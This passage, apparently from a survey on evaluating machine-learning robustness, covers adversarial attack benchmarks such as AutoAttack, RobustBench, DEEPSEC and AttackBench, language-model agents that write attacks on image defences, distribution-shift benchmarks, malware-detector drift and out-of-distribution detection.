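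AutoAttack warns that its result is doubtful if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, which is one of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The idea came from k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 additional points. When the organisers gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

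As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench was 73.71%. The network that achieved it had trained on 300 million additional synthetic images and classified 93.68% of unattacked images correctly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same measure. The best robust accuracy for CIFAR-100 was 42.66%. Neither list had an entry dated later than 2024, so either progress has slowed or designers have lost interest in submitting entries.

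*VanillaBench* (2026) argues that RobustBench leaves out ordinary models, which makes it hard to see how much accuracy robust models lose when they are not under attack. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list does include one ordinary model, with 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. Its CIFAR-100 list includes none, and *VanillaBench* finds that robust models still lose a substantial amount of accuracy without an attack on CIFAR-100.

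### DEEPSEC and the case for testing the tester

An error in a shared test undermines every comparison that relies on it. In 2019, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences in a common framework. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, found that DEEPSEC's results could not be used to compare attacks and defences.

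The most serious fault was in the design of DEEPSEC, which made adversarial examples for an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, so it never ran an attack directly on the defences it was supposed to test. It also ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. A defence that scores 90% against nine attacks and 0% against a tenth averages 81%, even though an attacker would use the tenth.

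The code had faults too. DEEPSEC reported that a simple one-step attack succeeded on 30.4% of handwritten digits, but Carlini's implementation succeeded on 66% with the same model. Over sixteen runs of DEEPSEC's own implementation, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, large enough to make many of the reported differences meaningless. The platform's adversarial training used a small network, mixed in unaltered images, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. This poor copy of a good method did worse than a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results.

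One comparison between attacks was also misleading. DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for one attack and 16.3% for another, but it had tested the first on only 134 images and the second on 1,000. The attack with the lower rate therefore succeeded on more images, about 163 compared with about 52.

Carlini examined four of the attacks and one defence, and all five had at least one significant flaw. Some of the evidence was in the published tables, where an attacker with a budget of 0.6 did worse than one with a budget of 0.2. The platform's developers hadn't compared their code with existing versions in CleverHans, which could have revealed several of the faults.

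### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) applies this lesson to attacks themselves. It compares 20 attack methods in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. The researchers ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and, after dropping some weak implementations, on four ImageNet models. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its subtotals of 510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet add up to 650.

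To compare attacks fairly, AttackBench limits each one to 2,000 passes through the model. This total includes forward passes, which compute an answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. AttackBench counts passes instead of steps because some attacks need several passes per step or restart from new points. Software wrapped around the model counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit, and keeps the best adversarial example found up to then. An ordinary attack uses one forward and one backward pass per step, so it gets 1,000 steps.

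The score measures how small a change each attack needs. For every image, AttackBench records the smallest change with which the attack succeeded. From these it plots robust accuracy against the budget ε, and a stronger attack produces a curve that falls faster. It then builds a reference curve from the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. The optimality of an attack on one model is

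ξ = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to ε₀. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 brightness levels, so that ρ · ε₀ is 9. If the attack's area is 4.5 and the reference area is 3, its optimality is 4.5/6, or 75%. The final score is the average over all models of one dataset.

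The best attacks came close to the reference. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the targeted version of AutoPGD scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10. No attack reached 100%, which supports running several and keeping the best result for each image. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step size, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

Implementations of the same attack scored very differently. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, AutoPGD's original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored 26%. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the gap was smaller, 97.5% against 77.5%. On ImageNet, also with a limit on each pixel, the original code scored only 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the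 logit ratio.

Some of these gaps come from default settings rather than bugs. ART's version of AutoPGD restarts from five random points by default, while the original uses one. AutoPGD needs a fixed perturbation budget, so AttackBench runs it repeatedly to find the smallest ε that works, and the restarts use up the 2,000 passes before the search reaches small budgets. The same code might give good results to a tester who wants accuracy at a single budget and has time to spare. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs, including one that crashed an attack when an image's label had a certain value.

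The score compares each attack with a reference curve, which is the best result of the attacks in the pool. If all of them miss the same adversarial examples, an attack could score close to 100% and still be far from the true minimum, and more computing would not fix this. AttackBench also runs every attack with its default settings, apart from a few adjustments to fit the limit on passes. Researchers can therefore use it to find a good general-purpose attack, but not to tell whether that attack suits a new defence.

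### Comparable results or stronger attacks

Designers can run a fixed suite repeatedly while they develop a defence, and keep whatever raises the score. Even without intending to cheat, they may keep changes that only hinder the attacks in the suite, because they can't tell from the score alone whether a change makes the model safer.

RobustBench provides some evidence of whether other attacks reduce accuracy further than AutoAttack does, because it lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy reported for each model. Four entries add a component to a model already on the leaderboard. MeanSparse makes the features inside a network sparser, and the neural ODE block replaces part of the network with a differential equation.

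| Added component | Dataset | Original model, lowest known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top entry | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component appeared to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under an attack that took the component into account. For MeanSparse, this attack was AutoPGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, adding adversarial examples made on the original model was enough. Under AutoAttack alone, a MeanSparse model would rank first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

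People tend to attack the entries they distrust, so these four are not a random sample. For most of the other entries, the two figures are identical or differ by about 0.1 points or less. That fits the view that AutoAttack is accurate for ordinary adversarial training, but identical figures may also mean nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

The best argument for fixed suites is that their supporters don't rely on them alone. The RobustBench website describes adaptive attacks as slow and, by definition, impossible to standardise, but also as a welcome complement. It argues that a fixed suite is accurate for most models if the entry rules exclude the defences it evaluates badly. Ensemble Everything Everywhere supports this argument. AutoAttack greatly overstated the defence's robustness, but the rules would have excluded it because it uses random noise. An earlier site, RobustML, relied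 on volunteers to attack each model, but according to Croce and colleagues it received too few evaluations to give a full picture of the field.

On the other side, a comparable but wrong number has little use, and entry rules exclude many of the new ideas that most need testing. Adaptive attacks also don't have to be alike for two models to be compared. Any valid adversarial example counts, so one can compare the models by the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each. This comparison can be unfair if the models were not attacked with equal effort, since dozens of researchers may have attacked a famous model, while a new one may have been attacked only by its designers.

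A low score under AutoAttack is enough to reject a claim of robustness, and the test takes little effort to run. A high score is fairly good evidence that another variant of adversarial training is robust, but weak evidence for a defence with a new component until someone has attacked that component.

### Can AI agents supply the adaptive attacks?

An automated attacker that analysed each defence and spent the same effort on all of them would remove much of the conflict between tailoring attacks and comparing defences fairly. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) took a modest step in this direction with software that automatically combines known attacks, including those in AutoAttack, into a suite. Because it relies on known attacks, it can't find a way to get a gradient through an unfamiliar defence.

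Language models can at least try to automate adaptive attacks, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack against it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the models do this. The team included Florian Tramèr, who had earlier concluded with others that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

AutoAdvExBench started from 612,495 papers and used software to narrow these down to 1,652 that might propose defences. A manual review then picked out 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work. The final benchmark has 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences from a self-study course whose teachers had rewritten published ideas as short, clean exercises.

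The language model gets the paper, the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 altered images that stay within the budget. A program can then score the attack just by running the defence on the returned images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy without an attack.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend this to a full PGD attack. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, the agent broke 18 of the 24 textbook defences but only six or nine of the 51 research defences (the paper gives both figures). With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke fewer textbook defences (13) but more research defences (11), so success on the textbook defences was a poor predictor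 of success on the research ones.

Most failures were in programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and found a useful gradient step for 13. No language model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Another failure was in understanding, as the agent never found the correct fix when a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way. Finding that fix is the part of the job that most needs an adaptive attack.

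A perfect score may be impossible under the benchmark's rule. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 87.14% without an attack and 44.04% under AutoAttack. That is still above half of its original accuracy (43.57%), so AutoAttack would not count as having broken it. The benchmark deliberately includes at least one defence of this kind, so 11 out of 51 understates the share of breakable defences that the agent broke.

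These scores date from March 2025. Language models have since become much better at long programming tasks, which were the main obstacle, so the scores are probably far below what agents could achieve in late 2026. Even then, the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

With a capable enough agent, testers could standardise the attacker instead of the attack, by giving the same agent the same time and money for every defence. A designer could still run the agent during development and keep whatever it fails to break, and switching to a better agent would still make old scores hard to compare with new ones. The agent might also know published attacks on older defences, so its results on those defences would overstate its skill against new ones. In 2025 such knowledge hardly mattered, since even giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't help much.

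### Whether anyone runs these tests

Outside research, the usual problem in the early 2020s was that nobody tested for attacks at all. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who built or supplied data for machine-learning models in companies. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on such models. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, or considered doing so, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

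The reasons had little to do with the quality of the tests. Several participants thought of security as a separate field, or as a matter of keeping data from leaking. Clients and managers didn't ask for such tests, company training covered passwords and phishing, and it was often unclear whether the machine-learning team or the security team was responsible. Research papers were difficult, and one participant guessed that about one practitioner in ten could read them. That participant worked on military data and was the only one whose assigned work had explicitly included the threat.

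Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and chose people for variety, so their figures don't estimate how common testing was across the industry. The figures are also several years old. The participants most clearly lacked an outside requirement, which the AI Act's robustness duties for high-risk systems will create when they take effect. Companies' choice of attacks will then matter, and Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on ready-made attack code in regulated settings without checking it first.

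## Distribution shift and the choice of which changes to test

Testing a model under distribution shift is simpler in one respect than testing it under attack. The tester runs the model on shifted data and counts its mistakes, and doesn't have to search for bad inputs with an attack that might fail. The hard part is choosing the data, because the world can change in far more ways than anyone can test.

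### Three kinds of shift

Inputs x and labels y come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a new advertising library becomes popular with the developers of harmless and malicious apps alike. More apps now contain its code, but an app with a given set of features is as likely to be malicious as before.
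- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. A criminal group floods an app store with copies of existing malware, so the share of malicious apps doubles, but each kind of app looks the same as before.
- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. At first, almost every app that reads incoming text messages is stealing login codes. Then banks release apps that read the codes to save customers from typing them, and the same features now often belong to a harmless app.

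Each kind of shift calls for a different test. Under label shift, a detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, so a tester can calculate the new F1 score without new data. In *TESSERACT*, a 2018 study of Android malware detection, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues collected estimates of the share of malware among Android apps, which ranged from 6% to 18.8%. The detector in the earlier F1 example, with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, would have an F1 score of 70% at the lower share and 88% at the higher one. Covariate shift requires a test on apps with the new features. Concept shift requires fresh labels, because the apps may look like the old ones.

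Real changes usually mix all three, and the terms vary between papers. Pendlebury and colleagues use "concept drift" for any difference between the training data and later data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in P(y) and "mechanism shift" for a change in P(x | y).

### No worst case and no budget

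Robust accuracy depends on the worst change within a budget. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to everyday corruption as an average instead. If c is a corruption such as fog, and C is the distribution of corruptions that a model meets, the score is

E over c from C of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Unlike robust accuracy, this average can rise when the tester adds another condition. A model that gets 60% of images right in fog and 70% in snow averages 65%. If the tester adds slightly brighter images and the model gets 90% of those right, the average rises to 73%, although the model is no better in bad weather. The formula also requires knowing how often each corruption occurs in the world. Nobody generally knows this, so benchmarks tend to weight all their corruptions equally.

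A score under shift therefore describes only the shifts in the test. For example, a model's accuracy in snow puts no upper or lower bound on its accuracy in a sandstorm. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) conclude in *Machine Learning Robustness* that a claim of robustness must specify the range of changes it covers and how much performance loss the application can tolerate, which is less for a medical system than for a spam filter.

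### Corrupting images with software

The easiest way to build a test is to alter existing images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions include snow, fog, low contrast, JPEG compression, and several kinds of noise and blur. The labels stay the same, so nobody has to relabel the images.

Some corruptions do more damage than others. To put them on one scale, the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c and strength s, with error rate E,

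CE_c = (Σₛ E of the model) / (Σₛ E of AlexNet)

The mean of the 15 values is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. ResNet-50's error rate on clean images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, so it reduced errors by almost half on clean images but by only about a quarter on corrupted ones.

A second measure, relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, to show how much error the corruption adds. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 40% to 80% in fog, and a newer network's rises from 20% to 60%. The newer network has a corruption error of 75 but a relative corruption error of 100, because both networks' errors rose by 40 points. On this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better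 on all images.

The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50 scored 57 on changes in brightness but 89 on blur that imitates frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions, and they cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for a model to handle others.

They also tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, on small everyday changes to the image, such as a tilt or shift. It made the model's answers considerably more stable, so a method that fails against an attacker can still be useful when nobody is attacking.

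### Collecting the test set again

A second approach is to gather new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid any shift. They repeated the procedure that had produced the ImageNet validation set, using images from the same website and a similar period and giving the people who checked the labels the same instructions. Accuracy on the resulting set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a similar remake of CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points.

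Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. The first was chance, which could account for only about one percentage point with 10,000 images. The second was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over many years. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. A small difference in how people selected the images had apparently lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

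For ImageNet, a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The formula predicts 66.7% for a network with 78.3% on the original set, and the measured figure was 67.0%.

### Data from other places and later years

The third approach uses shifts that happened in the world. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets of such shifts in *WILDS*. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from a different hospital. In another, a model classifies satellite images taken years after its training images. The main result, as summarised in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), is that accuracy on the shifted data remained substantially lower, even for methods that excelled on synthetic tests.

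Natural data are realistic, but they make it harder to tell what caused a low score. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the satellite dataset combines later images with a different mix of labels in African and non-African regions. ImageNet-C isolates each change, but its fog comes from an algorithm. A tester who wants to know both whether a model will fail and why needs more than one kind of test. Even a large collection may leave gaps. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* also describes NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images whose designers measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found only a narrow range.

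### The rule for choosing the final model

Researchers have proposed many training methods meant to help under distribution shift. In domain generalization, a model trains on data from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and has to work on a domain it has never seen, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed to compare such methods fairly (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They trained 45,900 networks to test nine methods on seven image datasets.

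Every method has settings, so each run produces several candidate models, and someone has to choose one. In ordinary testing, one would choose the candidate that does best on held-out data from the same source as the test set. Here, no such data should be available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
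- Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the rest, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrain on all of them.
- Choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. This rule uses information that a real developer wouldn't have, so they treat its results as a reference, not a valid benchmark score.

The table compares plain training, which minimises the average error, with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. The last two columns show averages over DomainBed's other six datasets.

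| Rule for choosing the model | Colored MNIST, plain training | Colored MNIST, IRM | Other six, plain training | Other six, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM is nearly 12 points ahead of plain training under the third rule and level with it under the first. The overall ranking also depends on this dataset. Across all seven datasets, IRM averages 69.2% and plain training 68.9% under the third rule, compared with 66.0% and 67.0% under the first.

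A likely reason is that the first rule selects the wrong candidate. Suppose one candidate relies on colour and scores 85% on the training domains but 10% on the test domain, where the colours are reversed. Another relies on shape and scores 75% on both. The first rule picks the candidate that relies on colour, so producing the better model does not improve a training method's reported result.

Under each of the three rules, no method beat plain training by more than one point on average. Plain training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that the other methods might improve with the same changes. Above all, they recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose the final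 model.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores overstated the performance of every corrected model, and that on one dataset of faces, choosing settings by those scores gave the wrong ones. When a validation set contains only two examples of a rare group, a long search through settings can produce a model that gets both right by luck.

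### Where these benchmarks stand now

The ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and DomainBed figures above are dated because they come from networks trained on much less data than current models. On PACS, DomainBed's dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for plain training and 87.3% for the best method, an apparent gain of 3.5 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 85.7% for plain training in 2020, so about half of that gain could depend on how well the baseline is run.

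Larger gains may come from pretraining on data from the web. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* describes dramatic improvements on these benchmarks but finds it unclear whether the methods are getting better. Sketches are not an unfamiliar domain for a model pretrained on millions of them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated and that the tests are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data included the test images. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, recommends pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all, and testing on several unseen domains instead of one.

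High scores on old image benchmarks therefore don't mean that distribution shift is solved. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested malicious-prompt classifiers on datasets that were not in their training data. One classifier lost 8.4 points. Seven standard remedies changed the results by −1.75 to +0.7 points, so none closed the gap.

### Does familiar accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

The linear relationship that Recht and colleagues found is common. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by John Miller and colleagues, reports a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data across many models. The correlation holds for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite and wildlife images from WILDS, and for a synthetic task of estimating an object's position.

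Researchers usually plot Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy rather than the accuracy itself, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A step from 98% to 99% becomes about eleven times as long as a step from 50% to 51%. On this scale, the models lie close to a straight line.

If the line holds, a developer can estimate how a new model will do on shifted data from an ordinary test. The line also allows a stricter test of methods meant to improve robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe effective robustness, a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts. A model that moves up along the line is a better classifier, but its effective robustness has not increased. By the ImageNetV2 formula, a model that scores 80% on the original images should score 68.6% on the new ones. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

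The pattern has exceptions. A 2023 study by Damien Teney and colleagues, cited in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested a more varied selection of models and found other patterns on some real datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the correlation, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse after the shift. In their experiments, this happened on Colored MNIST and on satellite images when many labels were wrong. On the satellite images, the usual pattern returned when training stopped before the model had fitted the wrong labels.

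### What a straight line can hide

The pattern could mean that spurious features are rarely a problem. If models relied heavily on them, those features would help on familiar data and hurt elsewhere, and the line would not hold as often as it does.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. One example is the road-sign classifier that recognises speed-limit signs by the concrete barrier behind them. If the tester again photographs signs beside motorways, but in another city, the barrier still helps, and the models that rely on it most will score well in both cities. The results form a neat line, but the test hasn't checked how the models do without the barrier. They would do worse in side streets, where the signs have no barrier behind them, and the line would disappear.

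Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states roughly that the spurious correlation must reverse or become much weaker in the test data. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, so by this argument those datasets cannot be used to detect such reliance.

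Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model would do well at any hospital where most X-rays show treated patients, but could miss the patients who still need treatment.

A benchmark is a poor test for spurious features if models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall along a clear line, but one without such a line isn't necessarily a good test. Sanyal and colleagues found that wrong labels can also break the line, so a tester who selects benchmarks only because they lack it may end up with noisy data.

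Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues add that a line can appear in average accuracy even when it doesn't hold for most of the data. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A on familiar images, and a shifted test set has 1,000 images. On 770 of them, A gets 600 right and B gets 580. On the other 230, A gets 100 right and B gets 180. B gets more right overall, 760 to A's 700, although it does worse on the group that makes up 77% of the images.

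To look for such subsets, they trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each model classified correctly. An algorithm then selected images so that accuracy on the selection would correlate as negatively as possible with familiar accuracy. They tested each selection on models that had not been used to make it.

| Dataset | Size of shifted test set | Largest subset with a clear negative correlation |
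|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | about 75% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | about 50% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | about 40% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | about 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | about 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second.

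Several checks suggest that the negative correlation is not just a product of searching through enough images to find a subset that has it. The correlation stayed negative, though its strength changed, for models that the algorithm had not used, even those with entirely different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The result also does not seem to come from mislabelled or generally difficult images. Wrong labels could produce a negative correlation, since a better model is more likely to disagree with them, but the images that models most often misclassified showed almost no correlation.

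It is less clear what the subsets have in common. In the X-rays, some conditions affecting the lining of the lungs were modestly more common in the subset (68% against 61%). The other datasets mostly lack the information needed to explain the selection. Salaudeen and colleagues also acknowledge the view that a correlation which holds on average isn't spurious. B is still the better model for a developer who cares only about total errors, but a hospital that has to treat every patient safely can't choose a model on its average alone.

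### Testing malware detectors on the future

Malware detection offers a natural order for the data, because every app has a date. A developer can train only on apps that already exist, but a random split puts apps from every year into both the training set and the test set. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the model often trains on one variant and meets another in the test. Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

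1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a model can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by which Android functions they use.
3. The share of malware in the test set must match the share in the world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They applied these rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a detector that models the order in which an app calls Android functions. The table gives the F1 scores. In each column, the training and test sets contain the same share of malware.

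| How the apps were split | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Testing on apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

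With a realistic share of malware in the test set, training only on past apps cut DREBIN's F1 score from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32. With 90% malware, the scores barely dropped. That result is misleading, because a program that flags every app as malware would score 0.95 on such a test set, compared with 0.18 at 10% malware.

Changes in the apps may not account for the whole drop. The detectors trained on apps from all three years in the random split, but only on apps from 2014 in the realistic split. Pendlebury and colleagues also excluded apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the source collection. These apps are probably among the hardest to classify, so real performance could be even lower.

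To summarise a detector's decline in one number, they proposed the area under time (AUT). It averages the score over N test periods, with each pair of neighbouring periods contributing its midpoint:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ (f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)) / 2

If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three periods, AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. A detector that scored 0.7 throughout would have the same AUT, so the scores for individual periods are also useful, especially the last one. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a neural network 0.64. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by the scores in the original papers. The Android malware contest described earlier used AUT as its drift score, with nine harmless apps for every malicious one in its test sets.

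Retraining helps only partly. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that retrained detectors may still perform inconsistently over time. Newer datasets come already split by time. *McNdroid* (2026), for example, provides 858,859 samples, with training sets that precede the test sets.

Recent studies find the same decline. *Moirae* (2026) trained existing detectors on apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested them on apps from each of the next five years. The accuracy of one detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. *MARD* (2026) also tested CL-Malware on apps from 2021 and measured 71.43%. Both tests ordered the data by time, but their results differ by about ten points. This suggests that time order alone does not make scores comparable, because the choice of apps and the details of training also matter.

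Both papers propose systems of AI agents that hold up much better. Moirae, which was not trained on the older apps, stayed between about 87% and 92% accuracy throughout, although the share of malicious apps it caught fell to about 77% in 2021. But the comparison may break the first of the three rules. If the AI model behind such a system was trained on text written after 2016, that text may have described the malware in the test, which is information the older detectors could not have had. A fairer test would use only malware that appeared after the AI model's training data ended.

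## Scoring whether a model notices unfamiliar inputs

Tests of distribution shift measure how often a model is wrong on changed data, but for some inputs, none of the answers the model can give is right. If the road-sign classifier can only answer "stop sign" or "speed limit", both answers are wrong for a photograph of a give-way sign, and the model should decline to answer or pass the photograph to a person. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising such inputs.

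### Answering and declining to answer

A stop sign under snow is out-of-distribution for a model trained on autumn photographs, but the model should still classify it as a stop sign. Most research on detection therefore concentrates on inputs from new classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), who maintain a widely used benchmark for detectors, write in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a model should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. The *Response Letter for OOD Survey* (2021) explains that the survey left out a separate analysis of changes in style because readers might start trying to get high scores for flagging them.

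A give-way sign on a familiar street corner is the opposite case. Nearly everything in the photograph resembles the training data, but the model should decline. If a stop sign is also visible in the background, the right response depends on how "out-of-distribution" is defined. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as out-of-distribution only if it contains no object from a known class.

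An adversarial example made from a stop sign still belongs to a known class, so the best response is the correct label. Flagging it as unfamiliar is second best, but safer than labelling it "speed limit". An attacker could also alter a sign from an unfamiliar class, such as a give-way sign, until the detector accepts it. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested 16 detectors under attack and recommends testing every new detector on a common set of adversarial examples. Its roadmap puts adaptive attacks last and does not treat withstanding them as the ultimate goal. That standard is too lenient for a system with real attackers, since adaptive attacks defeated all ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017.

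### From a score to a decision

Most detectors leave the classifier unchanged and compute a score from its output. The simplest score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the probability of the most likely class. If the classifier gives "stop sign" 0.55 and "speed limit" 0.45, the score is 0.55.

Other detectors measure distance. Let h(x) be the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes just before its final layer. The Mahalanobis detector finds the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and their covariance Σ. Its score is the distance to the nearest class:

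d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that normally vary a lot. With uncorrelated features, a difference of 2 adds 4 to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.04 if it is 10.

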